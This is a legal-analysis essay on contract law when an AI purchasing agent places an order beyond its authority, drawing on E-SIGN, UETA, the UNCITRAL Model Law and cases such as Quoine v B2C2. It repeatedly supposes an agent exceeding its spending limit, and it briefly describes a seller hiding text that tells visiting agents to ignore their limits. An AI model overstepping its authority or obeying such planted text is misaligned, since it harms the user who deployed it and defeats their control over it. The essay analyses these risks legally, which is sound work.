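The U.S. federal rule comes from Congress' *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (2000), usually called E-SIGN. Under section 101(h), a court can't deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". FindLaw's *The New Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* quotes the definition of an electronic agent, which covers any program that acts or responds without a person reviewing the action at the time, so an AI agent easily qualifies.

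Because the statute says "solely", the firm loses only the defence that no employee saw the server order. It can still raise any other defence, including that the order isn't "legally attributable" to it. E-SIGN doesn't define that phrase, so a court has to look to state law and choose between agency law and the tool theory. FindLaw warned that people who let bots act for them online might face "enormous, unintended liability". That seems to overstate E-SIGN's effect, since section 101(h) doesn't make anyone liable for an order that other law wouldn't attribute to them.

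Australia has a similar rule. Mondaq's *Press 1 to form contract, press 2 to make counter-offer* explains that since June 2011 two automated message systems have been able to form a contract with no person involved. Under section 15C of the Electronic Transactions Act, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed what the systems did.

Section 15 of the same Act, on attribution, is more useful to the firm (Australian Government, 2025). Unless the parties agree otherwise, it binds the apparent sender of a message only if that person sent or authorized it, though the ordinary rules on apparent authority still apply. The firm could argue that it never authorized the server order, but the seller would reply that the firm sent the order itself, using software.

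The more detailed rules come from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every American state except New York has adopted. E-SIGN allows a state's version of UETA to replace it. Under section 14 of UETA, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. According to the official comments, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine.

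That explanation works well for a stock-control program that reorders printer paper when fewer than ten boxes remain, because somebody chose the paper and the threshold. It works less well for an AI agent that buys servers, since nobody at the firm or the developer programmed it to buy them. But the firm did choose to use the agent, and a court would probably find that sufficient. The law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* considers the legal basis of electronic transactions well established despite the novelty of AI agents. That is true of software's ability to form a contract, but it is much less clear whom an out-of-scope contract binds.

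### Whose act the order was

Section 9 of UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was "the act of the person". The seller can prove this in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked. The comments treat an electronic agent as its user's tool, and the agent's acts as the user's own.

One example in the comments is a computer programmed to order goods when it receives inventory information "within particular parameters". The resulting purchase order is attributable to the computer's owner. The $40,000 order fell outside the parameters, so the firm could argue that the example doesn't cover it. That argument is fairly weak. The comments also say that people are generally responsible for the results of the tools they use, because a tool has no will of its own.

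The drafters thought that, within the useful life of the Act, electronic agents might come to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and suggested that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. A judge who wanted to treat an AI agent as more than a tool could cite this comment, although it doesn't indicate which party should benefit.

Even when a record is attributed to a party, its effect under section 9(b) depends on the context, including any agreement between the parties. The firm and the fourth seller had not agreed that orders above $2,000 need a manager's signature. If they had, a court could hold that the server order was the firm's act but had no effect as an acceptance.

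Security procedures can make the firm's position worse. If its agent signs every order with a cryptographic key, the signature is good evidence that the order came from the firm and not from a hacker. But the seller cannot tell from the signature whether the agent was allowed to send the order unless the signed message also includes the agent's limits.

### Why UETA's error rule doesn't help

Section 10 looks more promising because it lets some people cancel transactions made in error. Suppose an employee buying through a seller's website types 20 servers instead of two, and the site has no confirmation page. Section 10(2) lets an individual avoid the effect of such an error. The individual must promptly tell the seller, must either return the goods or follow the seller's reasonable instructions, and must not have benefited from the goods. The parties can't contract out of this protection.

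If the firm's AI agent makes the same error, section 10(2) doesn't apply, because it covers only errors that an individual makes while dealing with another person's electronic agent. The comments call an error by the agent itself a "system error" and leave it to the rest of section 10 and the general law of mistake. Fowler, the journalist whose agent bought the eggs, would have had the same problem, because he had typed nothing wrong and the agent that made the error was his own.

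The reason for the difference is that a website's owner can easily add a confirmation page, and the threat of cancelled orders encourages it to do so. The fourth seller could add one too, but the firm's agent might click through it, and the seller can't redesign the agent.

Section 10(1) might help a firm that plans ahead. It applies when the parties have agreed to use a security procedure to detect changes or errors. If one party follows the procedure and the other doesn't, the first can avoid the effect of an erroneous record if the other would have caught the error by following the procedure too. Under the comments, this covers machine errors as well as human ones, such as when a buyer orders 100 widgets and the buyer's own system changes the figure to 1,000.

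The firm could therefore agree with its regular sellers that its purchasing department will send a separate daily list of approved orders, and that sellers will check each order against it. A seller that shipped the servers without checking would be at risk. But section 10 covers only changes and errors that occur in transmission between the parties. An agent's garbling of an approved order resembles the widget example, but if the agent decides on its own to buy servers, the order is transmitted without error, so a court might well hold that the firm can rely only on the law of mistake.

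### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts texts that countries can adopt as their own legislation. In July 2024 it adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which expressly covers systems that don't behave deterministically. Kern, in *From Code to Consent*, argues that UNCITRAL's earlier texts don't adequately address AI autonomy and that the Model Law is meant to fill that gap. Article 5 of the Model Law repeats the familiar rule that a contract isn't invalid solely because no person reviewed the actions that formed it.

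Article 7 sets the rules for attributing an automated system's actions to a person. If the parties have agreed on a procedure, that procedure governs. According to the guide published with the Model Law (UNCITRAL, 2025), the parties can agree in a framework contract or by accepting a platform's rules. Without an agreed procedure, article 7(2) attributes an action carried out by the system to the person who uses the system "for that purpose".

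The firm might argue that it used its agent for the purpose of buying parts from three approved sellers, not servers from a fourth. This argument is unlikely to succeed under the guide, by which a court should look objectively for the person with the strongest link to the action and may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefited. That person needn't have known about the individual steps the system took. The firm deployed the agent, set its limits and would receive the servers, so the order is almost certainly the firm's.

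Under Article 7(3), a court can't refuse to attribute an action solely because its outcome was unexpected, which rules out the firm's most natural reply. The guide leaves complaints about unexpected outcomes to other law, such as the rules on mistake.

The guide adds that article 7 isn't intended to displace agency law, but this concerns someone who uses a system on another person's behalf. If a buying service had run the agent for the firm, article 7 might attribute the order to the service, and agency law would determine whether the service could bind the firm. A firm that runs its own agent gets no help from this, because it has no intermediary whose authority it can dispute. Article 7 also doesn't affect any claim the firm might have against the company that supplied the agent.

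### Article 8 and unexpected actions

The drafters disagreed about whether to add a rule on unexpected actions. Some thought existing law was adequate and worried that a new rule would interfere with it. As a compromise, they made article 8 optional. The text UNCITRAL adopted puts it in square brackets, with a footnote inviting states to include it if they want to legislate on the subject.

Article 8 bars the counterparty from relying on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the counterparty knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user didn't expect it. An order covered by article 8 isn't void, because only the counterparty loses the right to rely on it. As with ratification, the firm could apparently still hold the seller to the bargain.

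The first condition is hard to apply to the server order. The test is objective, so the firm's own surprise isn't enough. During the drafting, an action was described as unexpected if the user would not have made the contract, or would have insisted on fundamentally different terms, had it known of the action from the outset. The server order clearly fits that description. But a seller could point to simulations such as Bank-World and argue that any reasonable firm expects its agent to exceed its limits occasionally.

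If courts accepted that argument, article 8 would protect users less as evidence of agents' unreliability accumulated. A better test would be whether the firm could have expected this particular order, and the guide's reference to the circumstances of "the particular action" supports that reading. Under that test, a $2,100 order from an approved seller was foreseeable, but the $40,000 order probably wasn't.

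Whether the second condition is met depends on what the seller knew or had reason to suspect. A seller that had seen the $2,000 limit knew that the firm didn't expect a $40,000 order, so it can't rely on the order. The seller with a year of paid invoices for similar amounts had no reason to suspect anything, so the firm owes the money. The new seller received an order for ordinary equipment at its list price. It had no reason to suspect anything either, unless something else about the order was odd, such as a two-person dental practice requesting forty servers.

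These results are close to those under agency law, except that the new seller no longer has to show apparent authority. It can rely on the order unless it should have known better, so the firm bears the risk of a limit it kept private. UNCITRAL's guide states that a party that uses an automated system for trade bears the risk of what the system produces, and that article 8 only softens this principle.

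Article 8 is more useful against manipulation because it covers outputs affected by third-party interference as well as programming errors. Suppose a seller hides text on its website instructing visiting AI agents to ignore their spending limits, and a firm's agent obeys and places an order over its limit. The seller can hardly deny knowing that the firm didn't expect the order. If an outsider planted the text without the seller's knowledge, the firm probably has to pay.

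A marketplace could also exclude this protection in the terms that every buyer accepts, because Article 8 begins with the words "Unless otherwise agreed by the parties". The article doesn't settle who has to prove what the seller knew. If the firm had to prove this, it would need evidence that is mostly in the seller's files.

### Who has adopted these rules

The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it, and there is little sign that any has. UNCITRAL's (2026) overview of its model laws, issued on 1 September, has no column for automated contracting, so it records no enactments. Some may still exist, because the newest text with a column dates from 2022 and a country may have borrowed articles without reporting it.

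Other bodies are trying to speed up adoption. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a model statute meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including this one. In May 2026, UNCITRAL's secretariat (2026) published a draft that would combine the Model Law with five older texts on electronic commerce. Consumer protection law would still apply unchanged. At its July session, UNCITRAL decided on future work on both the consolidated text and automated contracting.

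Consumers are less able than firms to negotiate terms or test an agent before using it. The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, developed from 2022 to February 2025, therefore cover more than attribution. They set design requirements for digital assistants, regulate how businesses supply them, and deal with the contracts the assistants make. They also address a supplier's liability to third parties. This could matter a great deal for out-of-scope purchases, because a third party might recover money from the supplier when neither the consumer nor the software can be made to pay. The rules are proposals, and the obligations they would place on businesses vary with size.

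The European Union may eventually legislate on AI-enabled contracting. LexisNexis' *EU considers regulating AI‑enabled automated contracting* (July 2024) reported that studies were under way and that the Digital Fairness Act, a planned reform of consumer law, might cover it.

### When one side makes a mistake

Under both UETA and the Model Law, the firm would have to rely on the ordinary law of unilateral mistake, where one party is wrong about something important and the other isn't. Courts allow this defence sparingly, since almost anyone who regrets a contract can claim to have misunderstood it.

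Under section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which American courts often follow, a contract is voidable for one party's mistake if the mistake concerns a basic assumption of the contract, materially affects the exchange, and is not a risk that the mistaken party bore. In addition, either enforcing the contract must be unconscionable, or the other party must have had reason to know of the mistake or have caused it.

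In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall* (2005), a website advertised laser printers worth S$3,854 for S$66 because of an employee's error, and six buyers ordered 1,606 of them. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the contracts were void because the buyers had known that the price was a mistake. If the other party should have known of a mistake but did not, and also behaved unconscionably, a Singapore court can set the contract aside.

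An AI agent's out-of-scope order fits this doctrine poorly, because it isn't obvious who was mistaken. Nobody at the firm had a false belief about the servers, because nobody there was thinking about them. The firm believed its agent would stay within the limit, but that is closer to a bad prediction than to a mistake about the contract. A court might also say that the firm accepted the risk when it let the agent buy without approval.

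### Quoine v B2C2

Singapore's Court of Appeal considered many of these problems in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded automatically. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update one of its programs, which then could no longer get prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing the orders that normally kept the market for ether and bitcoin active, and very few offers remained.

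Quoine's software then treated two customers who had traded with borrowed money as short of collateral, and began selling their bitcoin for ether at whatever price was available. B2C2's program was set to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each when it lacked market data, though the going rate was about 0.04. These fallback offers were almost the only ones left, so the two customers bought about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market price. No human on either side knew about the trades as they happened.

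A Quoine executive noticed the trades the next day and reversed them. B2C2 sued, arguing that Quoine had broken its contract by taking the bitcoin back, since filled orders were irreversible under Quoine's terms. Quoine replied, among other things, that the trades were void or voidable for unilateral mistake, in which case B2C2 could not enforce them.

The Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 on the contract claim by four judges to one. The majority doubted that there was a relevant mistake. The customers had assumed that the platform would never trade for them far from the market price, which was a belief about how the platform worked and not about the terms of the trades.

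Quoine also had to show that B2C2 knew of the mistake. Because B2C2's program could not know anything in the ordinary sense, the majority asked what its programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew or believed from when he wrote it until the trades took place. Quoine had to show that Boonen foresaw, or should have foreseen, trades at the fallback price that only a mistaken party would make, and that he meant to profit from them. The evidence didn't show this. Boonen had included the price mainly to protect B2C2 when market data failed. Without a valid defence of mistake, Quoine had no right to reverse the trades, even though the price was absurd.

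Lord Mance, dissenting, asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have recognized at once that something had gone badly wrong. On this approach, it does not matter that nobody was watching the trades when they were made, and a court could undo them in fairness to the customers.

The majority's test suits programs that do exactly what someone wrote. B2C2's program was one, since Boonen had chosen the number 10 himself. Suppose instead that the fourth seller also uses an AI agent to take orders. The developer trained the underlying model without thinking about servers, and the seller's staff wrote only a short instruction to accept profitable orders. It is hard to say whose mind a court should examine, and neither the developer nor the staff knew about the firm's limit.

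UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule for determining the state of mind of a person who uses an automated system. One suggestion was to infer it from the system's design and the circumstances in which the person put the system into operation. The drafters left the matter to judges, partly because countries' existing requirements vary so much.

If only human knowledge counted, sellers would benefit from having nobody check what their agents receive. If the firm's agent sends its $2,000 limit with the order, and the seller's agent reads it and accepts anyway, no person at the seller knows about the limit. Article 8 of the Model Law handles this better, because a seller that receives a limit in a readable form could reasonably be expected to know it. Lord Mance's approach would probably reach the same result.

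Neither approach would release the firm from an order that looked normal. A price 250 times too high is suspicious in itself, but a seller has no reason to question a $40,000 order for servers worth $40,000 when the only problem is that it violates a limit the seller never saw.

### Moffatt v Air Canada

Software can also cause trouble for its user by making a false statement. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket at once and apply for the reduction within 90 days. A page linked in the answer gave the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt applied after he flew, and the airline refused his application.

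In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot. Moffatt had no duty to check one part of the site against another.

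The Canadian decision conflicts less than it might seem to with the Hangzhou court's refusal to hold a company to its chatbot's promise, because the Canadian tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which doesn't require a promise. It requires a careless false statement and someone who reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. The Canadian ruling is also a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts.

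The firm could face this kind of claim even if the server order were void. If its agent had told the seller that a manager had approved the purchase, that statement alone wouldn't create apparent authority, but the seller could still argue that the firm carelessly let its software make false statements to suppliers. If the seller won, it would ordinarily recover what it lost by believing the statement, such as the cost of shipping the servers and taking them back, instead of the $40,000 price. That might divide the loss more fairly than full payment or none, but it means a void order could still cost the firm money.

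## Bodies whose unauthorized acts are already void, and who bears the loss

Courts and legislatures have already tried making unauthorized acts by organizations and officials void. Companies, local councils and government agencies can act only through people, and all three have escaped agreements by showing that they had no power to make them. Often the other party had done nothing wrong but still lost money.

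### Companies that went outside their objects

A company's memorandum of association is the public document that sets it up and lists its "objects", the businesses it may carry on. The objects of the Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company included making and selling railway carriages. The company bought a concession for a railway in Belgium and hired a contractor named Riche to build it. The company then backed out, and Riche sued.

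In *Ashbury v Riche* (1875), the House of Lords held that Ashbury's railway contract was *ultra vires* (beyond the company's powers) and therefore void. Even a unanimous shareholder vote couldn't have ratified it, as Goldenberg (1975) explains in *The Doctrine of Ultra Vires*, a paper on reforming the law of Alberta. A firm can ratify its agent's unauthorized order because it could have placed the order itself, but Ashbury couldn't ratify this contract because it had no legal capacity to build railways.

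Mr Justice Blackburn, one of the judges in the court below, had thought instead that a company could make any contract unless Parliament had clearly taken that power away, and he saw no sign that Parliament had. On his approach, the memorandum would restrict what the managers were allowed to do, but it would not make contracts outside it void. Legislatures adopted a similar approach a century later.

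Judges meant the doctrine to protect shareholders, who had invested in a carriage maker and not a railway builder. It was also supposed to reassure creditors that the company wouldn't waste its assets on unauthorized ventures.

The rule that a company's acts outside its objects (its stated purposes) are void did very little for creditors who supplied those ventures. In the *Jon Beauforte* case (1953), a company with power to make gowns started making veneered panels instead. A firm supplied coke to the panel factory without knowing that this business was outside the company's objects. The court relied on constructive notice, which treats everyone as knowing what a publicly filed document contains, whether or not they have read it. It declared the contract void, so the supplier could not claim the price.

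Goldenberg points out that the court didn't need constructive notice, because a contract that a company lacks the capacity to make is void whatever the supplier knew. Constructive notice mostly made the result look fairer, since the supplier could in theory have looked up the company's memorandum. Few suppliers did, and one that did would still have had to guess how a court would interpret the objects listed in it.

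Companies soon found ways around the doctrine. Their lawyers wrote memoranda listing every business the company might conceivably enter. Judges responded by treating the first few objects as the main ones and the rest as powers for pursuing them. The lawyers then added a clause stating that each object was independent of the others, and the courts upheld it. In *Bell Houses v City Wall Properties* (1966), the English Court of Appeal upheld a clause allowing any business that the directors honestly believed would go well with the existing one, even if they were wrong. A majority of the board could now authorize an outside contract, which even all the shareholders together could not do under *Ashbury*.

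Something similar would probably happen with AI agents. If out-of-scope orders were void, sellers would prefer to deal with agents with very broad authority, and some would insist on it. A firm could satisfy them by letting its agent buy "anything it reasonably considers useful to the business". Hardly any order would then be out of scope, and the firm would have given up its $2,000 limit.

### Why legislatures abandoned the doctrine

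Britain's Committee on Company Law Amendment (1945) called the ultra vires doctrine "an illusory protection for the shareholders" that could still trap outsiders. It gave the example of a company that runs taxis without the power to do so. The people who sold it the cabs, and even the drivers, might have no legal right to payment. The committee proposed giving every company the same powers as an individual in its dealings with outsiders. The limits in the company's memorandum would remain only as a contract with the shareholders about what the directors may do.

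Parliament didn't adopt the proposal at the time, because officials foresaw difficulties. By 1961, according to Furmston's *Notes of Cases*, the doctrine was widely felt to produce nothing but injustice. Britain partly abolished it on joining the European Economic Community, whose rules required protection for outsiders. As Estates Gazette explains, a person who dealt with a company in good faith could then enforce a transaction the directors had decided on, even if it was beyond the company's capacity.

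Under section 39 of the *Companies Act 2006*, nobody can challenge the validity of a company's act on the ground that its constitution left it without capacity. Section 40 protects anyone who deals with the company in good faith by treating the directors' power to bind it as free of any limit in the constitution. That person has no duty to ask about limits, and a court presumes good faith until someone proves otherwise. Even knowing that the directors are exceeding their powers isn't enough, by itself, to show bad faith.

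The limits still have some effect inside the company. A shareholder can ask a court to stop an unauthorized act in advance, though not once the company has a legal obligation to perform it, and directors who exceed their powers remain liable. American law is similar. Section 124 of the Delaware Code, which governs a large share of American corporations, provides that no corporate act is invalid merely because the corporation lacked the power to do it. The corporation can still claim its losses from the responsible officers or directors, and the state's Attorney General can ask a court to halt the unauthorized business or dissolve the corporation. The D.C. Code has much the same rule.

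In Hohfeld's terms, these statutes gave companies the power to make any contract and left directors with a duty not to make some of them. They replaced voidness with a ban, and a legislature that voided the unauthorized acts of AI agents would be doing the reverse. The ban works tolerably well for companies because directors can be sued and usually have something to lose. An AI agent has nothing to lose, so the case for voidness is stronger for software than for directors.

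The British Act also keeps some invalidity where an outsider has less need of protection. According to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, a company can cancel the transaction if the other party is an insider, such as one of its own directors. Charities also keep more of the old protection, because to hold a charity to an unauthorized act, an outsider generally has to show either that they didn't know the company was a charity, or that they paid in full and didn't know the act was unauthorized. A rule for AI agents could similarly let a user cancel an out-of-scope purchase when the seller also supplied the agent.

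### Councils and the interest-rate swaps

British local councils did not get the freedom that companies did, and this became expensive in the 1980s, after councils had begun making interest-rate swaps with banks. In a swap, one party pays a fixed rate of interest on a notional sum, and the other pays a rate that moves with the market. No one lends the notional sum, and usually only the difference between the two payments changes hands. A council with a large fixed-rate debt can use a swap to hedge (reduce its risk) or to bet on interest rates.

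The London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham, which had borrowed £390 million by March 1989, bet heavily on swaps in the hope that the profits would help pay the interest on its debt. It suspended payments on the swaps in February 1989. The district auditor challenged them, and the courts took almost two years to settle whether they were lawful. The Divisional Court held that all of them were unlawful, but the Court of Appeal held that some might be lawful. In *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council and Others* (1991), the House of Lords agreed with the Divisional Court, because a council can do only what Parliament expressly or impliedly authorizes, and Parliament had not authorized swaps. The council itself had argued for this result, which released it from its losing swaps.

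The ruling also voided the swaps of councils that had been far more careful. About 130 councils had made such contracts with about 80 banks, according to figures in the High Court's *Re Interest Rate Swap Litigation* (1991). The British Bankers' Association estimated that replacing the swaps would cost the banks between £500 million and £560 million. If everyone returned every past payment, the banks would receive only about £125 million net, because restitution returns what a party has paid but doesn't replace the future protection it expected.

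By the end of October 1991, 42 banks were suing 62 councils in 203 pending lawsuits. Eight councils had also sued banks for the money they had lost on their swaps, which they were entitled to recover because the swaps were void.

The banks could hardly have avoided this by being more careful. In *Local authority swaps* (1991), the Bank of England told a parliamentary committee that nobody had expressed doubts about the councils' powers until 1987, about five years after the market began. Some banks had asked councils for assurances that the swaps were valid and had received them, but a council can't acquire a power by assuring a bank that it has it.

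The Bank of England thought restitution was arbitrary, since it would unwind deals that both sides had already settled to their satisfaction. Councils that had used swaps prudently would have to repay their gains, and banks that had used them as hedges would be left exposed. The Bank described possible laws to validate some or all of the swaps retroactively. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that the government discussed with the banks how to soften the ruling, but the banks and councils ended up in court.

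In Islington's swap, a German bank paid the council £2.5 million upfront in June 1987, and the council paid back £1,354,474.07 in four instalments before it stopped. The trial judge ordered it to return the remaining £1,145,525.93. By the time the case reached the House of Lords as *Westdeutsche Landesbank Girozentrale v. Islington London Borough Council* (1996), only the interest was in dispute. The Lords decided by three to two to award simple rather than compound interest, according to Euromoney.

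Even completed swaps could be reopened. In *Kleinwort Benson Ltd. v. Lincoln City Council et al* (1999), a bank sought to recover £811,208 that it had paid to four councils under swaps from 1982 to 1985, which both sides had performed in full. The House of Lords allowed such claims in principle, abandoning a roughly 200-year-old rule that people can't recover money they paid because they misunderstood the law, as Stoakes recounts in *Keep your winnings on deposit*. If AI agents' out-of-scope purchases were void in this full sense, a firm or a seller might reopen an order years after delivery, so a statute would need a short deadline for such claims.

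Voidness may not protect the body whose powers were exceeded, either. Some Norwegian municipalities received money from a bank under swap contracts, invested it and lost about £26.7 million. According to vLex's description of the case, the English Court of Appeal agreed that the contracts were void but held that the bank could still recover what it had paid. A firm whose AI agent borrowed $40,000 without authority and lost it on a bad investment could likewise have to repay the lender.

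Parliament could have protected the banks in advance, as it had already protected lenders who made ordinary loans to councils. On the day of the *Hazell* ruling, a minister told the House of Lords that such a lender doesn't have to ask whether a council has power to borrow, and is entitled to repayment even if it doesn't. Parliament wanted councils to be able to borrow, and lenders would have charged more if they had to check. The lack of similar protection for swaps spared local taxpayers the cost of their councils' losing swaps, but left banks that had acted in good faith to bear it.

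### Officials who exceed their authority

The US government openly puts this risk on its counterparties. In 1945, wheat growers in Idaho applied for crop insurance from the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation, a government-owned company. They told its local agent that they were reseeding most of the crop on land where winter wheat had been growing. The corporation accepted the application, but after drought destroyed most of the crop, it refused to pay because its regulations excluded reseeded wheat of this kind. The growers hadn't known about the exclusion, and apparently the local agent hadn't either.

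The Supreme Court ruled for the corporation in *Federal Crop Insurance Corp v. Merrill* (1947). It held that anyone who makes an arrangement with the government takes the risk that the official is exceeding their authority. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the regulations bound the growers even if they did not know about them, because they had appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. This is constructive notice again, applied to a much longer document. Justice Jackson dissented, arguing that the government should be as scrupulous as it requires people to be when they deal with it.

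A government contractor therefore can't rely on apparent authority. Even a seller with a year of paid invoices generally has to show that the official had actual authority. The government can also recover unauthorized payments. In *United States v. Zenith-Godley Company*, an appeals court relied on *Merrill* to make companies return what they had been paid for their butter stocks.

Contractors tolerate this because the government makes authority fairly easy to check. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, a contracting officer receives a written certificate of appointment, usually called a warrant, that states any limits on the officer's authority. A careful contractor asks to see it, and if an engineer on the site requests extra work, waits for the contracting officer to sign a contract change before starting. A contractor who has already done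 the work can ask the agency to ratify the commitment, which the regulation allows if, among other conditions, the government has benefited and the price is fair. An official's unauthorized purchase is therefore often not strictly void, because the agency can still adopt it.

These precautions make sense for a construction firm with a $5 million contract and its own lawyers, but are much less realistic for a wheat grower or a grocery site that receives thousands of small orders a day. Software could make such checks practical for the grocery site too, if AI agents carried limits that a seller's system could read automatically.

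### Forged signatures

Section 3-403 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a narrow rule of this kind for cheques and similar instruments, has lasted with little controversy. The *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 3-403* makes an unauthorized signature ineffective as the signature of the person it names. If a thief signs a firm's name on a $40,000 cheque, the signature doesn't count as the firm's.

The rule also covers people who sign for someone else without actual or apparent authority, according to the official comment in the D.C. Code. If an organization requires two signatures and one is missing, its signature is unauthorized. An unauthorized signature still binds the person who wrote it, in favour of anyone who pays the cheque or gives value for it in good faith. The person named can also ratify the signature. Someone whose carelessness substantially contributed to a forgery can lose the right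 to assert the forgery.

The rule probably survives because it requires so little of innocent people. Most victims of forgery did nothing to suggest that the forger could sign for them. Those who did fall under the doctrine of apparent authority, and careless people can lose their protection. The *ultra vires* doctrine had no such exceptions, so the coke supplier lost even though the company had chosen to make panels and had ordered the coke itself.

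This rule only partly fits an AI agent that signs a promissory note for its user. If a court applies agency law and finds no authority, the user isn't liable, but the person who took the note can't sue the agent as they could a thief or clerk. If the court treats the agent as a tool, the user counts as the signer, and section 3-403 doesn't apply.

### When a counterparty will check

Whether voidness makes transactions safer depends largely on how counterparties respond to the risk. In a simple model, a seller decides whether to check an agent's authority before filling an order. Let *p* be the probability that an order is out of scope and *L* the seller's loss from filling one. A check costs *c* per order and detects a share *d* of out-of-scope orders.

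Without the check, the seller expects to lose *pL* on each order. With it, the seller pays *c* and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *d*)*L* on the orders that slip through. The check is therefore worthwhile when

*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*.

The figures here are purely illustrative. One order in 500 is out of scope (*p* = 0.002), and the check catches 95% of these (*d* = 0.95). If the seller has customized the servers and can recover almost nothing from them, it might lose $38,000, which justifies a check costing up to $72.20. If it can take the servers back and resell them at a loss of $7,000, the limit falls to $13.30. For a grocer who might lose $30 on an order, the limit is less than 6 cents.

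So voiding out-of-scope acts would lead sellers to check large orders, but not small ones unless checks became almost free. The grocer would accept the occasional loss or raise prices by a few cents. The result also depends heavily on *p*. At the 16% failure rate in the Bank-World simulation, the $38,000 loss would justify spending about $5,800 on a check, and many sellers would stop accepting orders from AI agents.

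A check can also wrongly reject valid orders. If the seller makes $4,000 on each server order and the check rejects 1% of valid ones, the seller loses an average of about $40 in profit per order. The check is then worth buying only if it costs less than about $32. If it rejects 2% of valid orders, it isn't worth using even if it's free.

The model helps explain why voidness worked better for some bodies than others. A federal contractor has a lot to lose and can read a warrant, so checking is worthwhile. The coke supplier had a modest order at stake and would have needed a lawyer to interpret the memorandum. The banks in the swaps cases had a lot to lose and did ask questions, but their checks caught nothing because the councils and their legal advisers had misunderstood the law too. In the model, *d* was zero for these banks, so checking was not worth any expense.

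### How users respond

If the seller bears the loss, the user has less reason to prevent it. Suppose the firm could pay $20 per order to have an employee approve it, which would lower the probability of an out-of-scope order from 0.002 to 0.0002. If the firm would bear a $38,000 loss from such an order, approval saves it an expected $68.40 per order, well over the $20 it pays. If such orders are void, approval saves the firm almost nothing, so the firm lets the agent buy unsupervised.

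The seller might then pay $50 for its own check. Including losses from the orders that the check misses, the total expected cost is $53.80 per order, whereas the firm's approval would have reduced it to $27.60. Voidness makes trade more expensive here because it puts the loss on the party with the more expensive precaution. It would make trade cheaper if the seller could check authority for a few cents.

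Users may also falsely call a deal unauthorized because they regret it. If the market price of the servers falls from $40,000 to $36,000 after the order, the firm can save $4,000 by claiming that its agent had a $2,000 limit. The limit may exist only in a settings file that the firm controls, and the seller can't easily tell whether someone changed it after the order.

The swaps cases show that whether a party invokes the limits on its own powers can depend on the market. The councils really did lack the power to make swaps, but Hammersmith had made them for years before it argued that they were all unlawful, and the councils that sued were the ones that had lost money. Goldenberg describes decisions in which courts did prevent one kind of opportunism. Borrowers tried to avoid repaying a loan by arguing that the lender had exceeded its powers, and the judges refused to let them keep the money.

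A seller that faces false claims would have good reason to demand proof that it could show to a court, not merely a message that the order is within limits. Suppose that users falsely disown one order in 200, and that a signed record of the agent's limits would let the seller defeat 90% of those claims. A check that produces such a record is then worth up to $243.20 on the $38,000 order, and about two-thirds of that value comes from defeating false claims.

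### Fees, deposits, warranties and insurance

One remedy is to charge the user a fee for disowning an order and give it to the seller. The fee has to exceed $4,000 to deter the firm from falsely disowning the servers after the price falls, but a firm whose agent really did malfunction has to pay it too.

The fee has to be even higher to make the firm take care. Approving an order costs the firm $20 and lowers its probability of paying the fee by 0.0018, so it will approve orders only if the fee is above about $11,100. That fee leaves the seller with a remaining loss of about $26,900. Because the firm now approves its orders, out-of-scope ones are so rare that the seller would pay only about $5 for a check, so it drops the $50 check and the firm's cheaper approval is the only precaution left.

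This result is attractive, but nobody setting a fee would know the probabilities or the cost of approval so precisely. The fee would also have to vary with the size of the order, since a flat $11,100 would be far too high for groceries. And it has to come from a statute or a separate agreement, such as a marketplace's terms, because a fee clause inside a void order is normally void too.

Deposits mainly solve the problem of collecting the money. A firm might leave $10,000 with a marketplace, which would use it to pay sellers with justified claims, so they wouldn't have to sue. A seller that accepts an agent's orders only up to the amount of the deposit hardly needs to check the agent's authority. But deposits tie up cash, which small firms may not have, and few people would put down money so that an agent can buy their groceries. Someone also has to decide which claims are justified.

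A deployer warranty is a promise to sellers, from the company that puts an agent into service, that the agent will stay within its authority. It would replace the warranty of authority that a human agent gives implicitly, since software can't pay damages for breaching one. If the user gives the warranty and has to cover the seller's whole loss, the user is no better off than if the order had been valid, and making the order void has achieved very little.

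The warranty is more useful if it comes from the agent's supplier because, unlike the firm or the seller, the supplier can make the agent more reliable for thousands of users at once. On the illustrative figures, covering $38,000 losses would cost the supplier an average of $76 per order, which it could add to its price. Its main difficulty is that it didn't write the user's instructions. If the firm says "parts" never included servers, the supplier may have to pay for an ambiguity the firm created. The firm and the seller also have little reason to contest a claim that somebody else will pay. A sensible supplier would therefore cover only breaches of limits the user had recorded in a fixed form before the order, and would cap the amount it pays.

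Insurance could spread the losses, but voidness affects who needs to buy it. If an out-of-scope order doesn't bind the firm, the firm isn't liable for the price and has little reason to insure against it. The seller would need its own policy or have to rely on one bought by the agent's supplier. Insured companies tend to become less careful, so an insurer would normally leave them with part of each loss and might require logs or approval for large orders.

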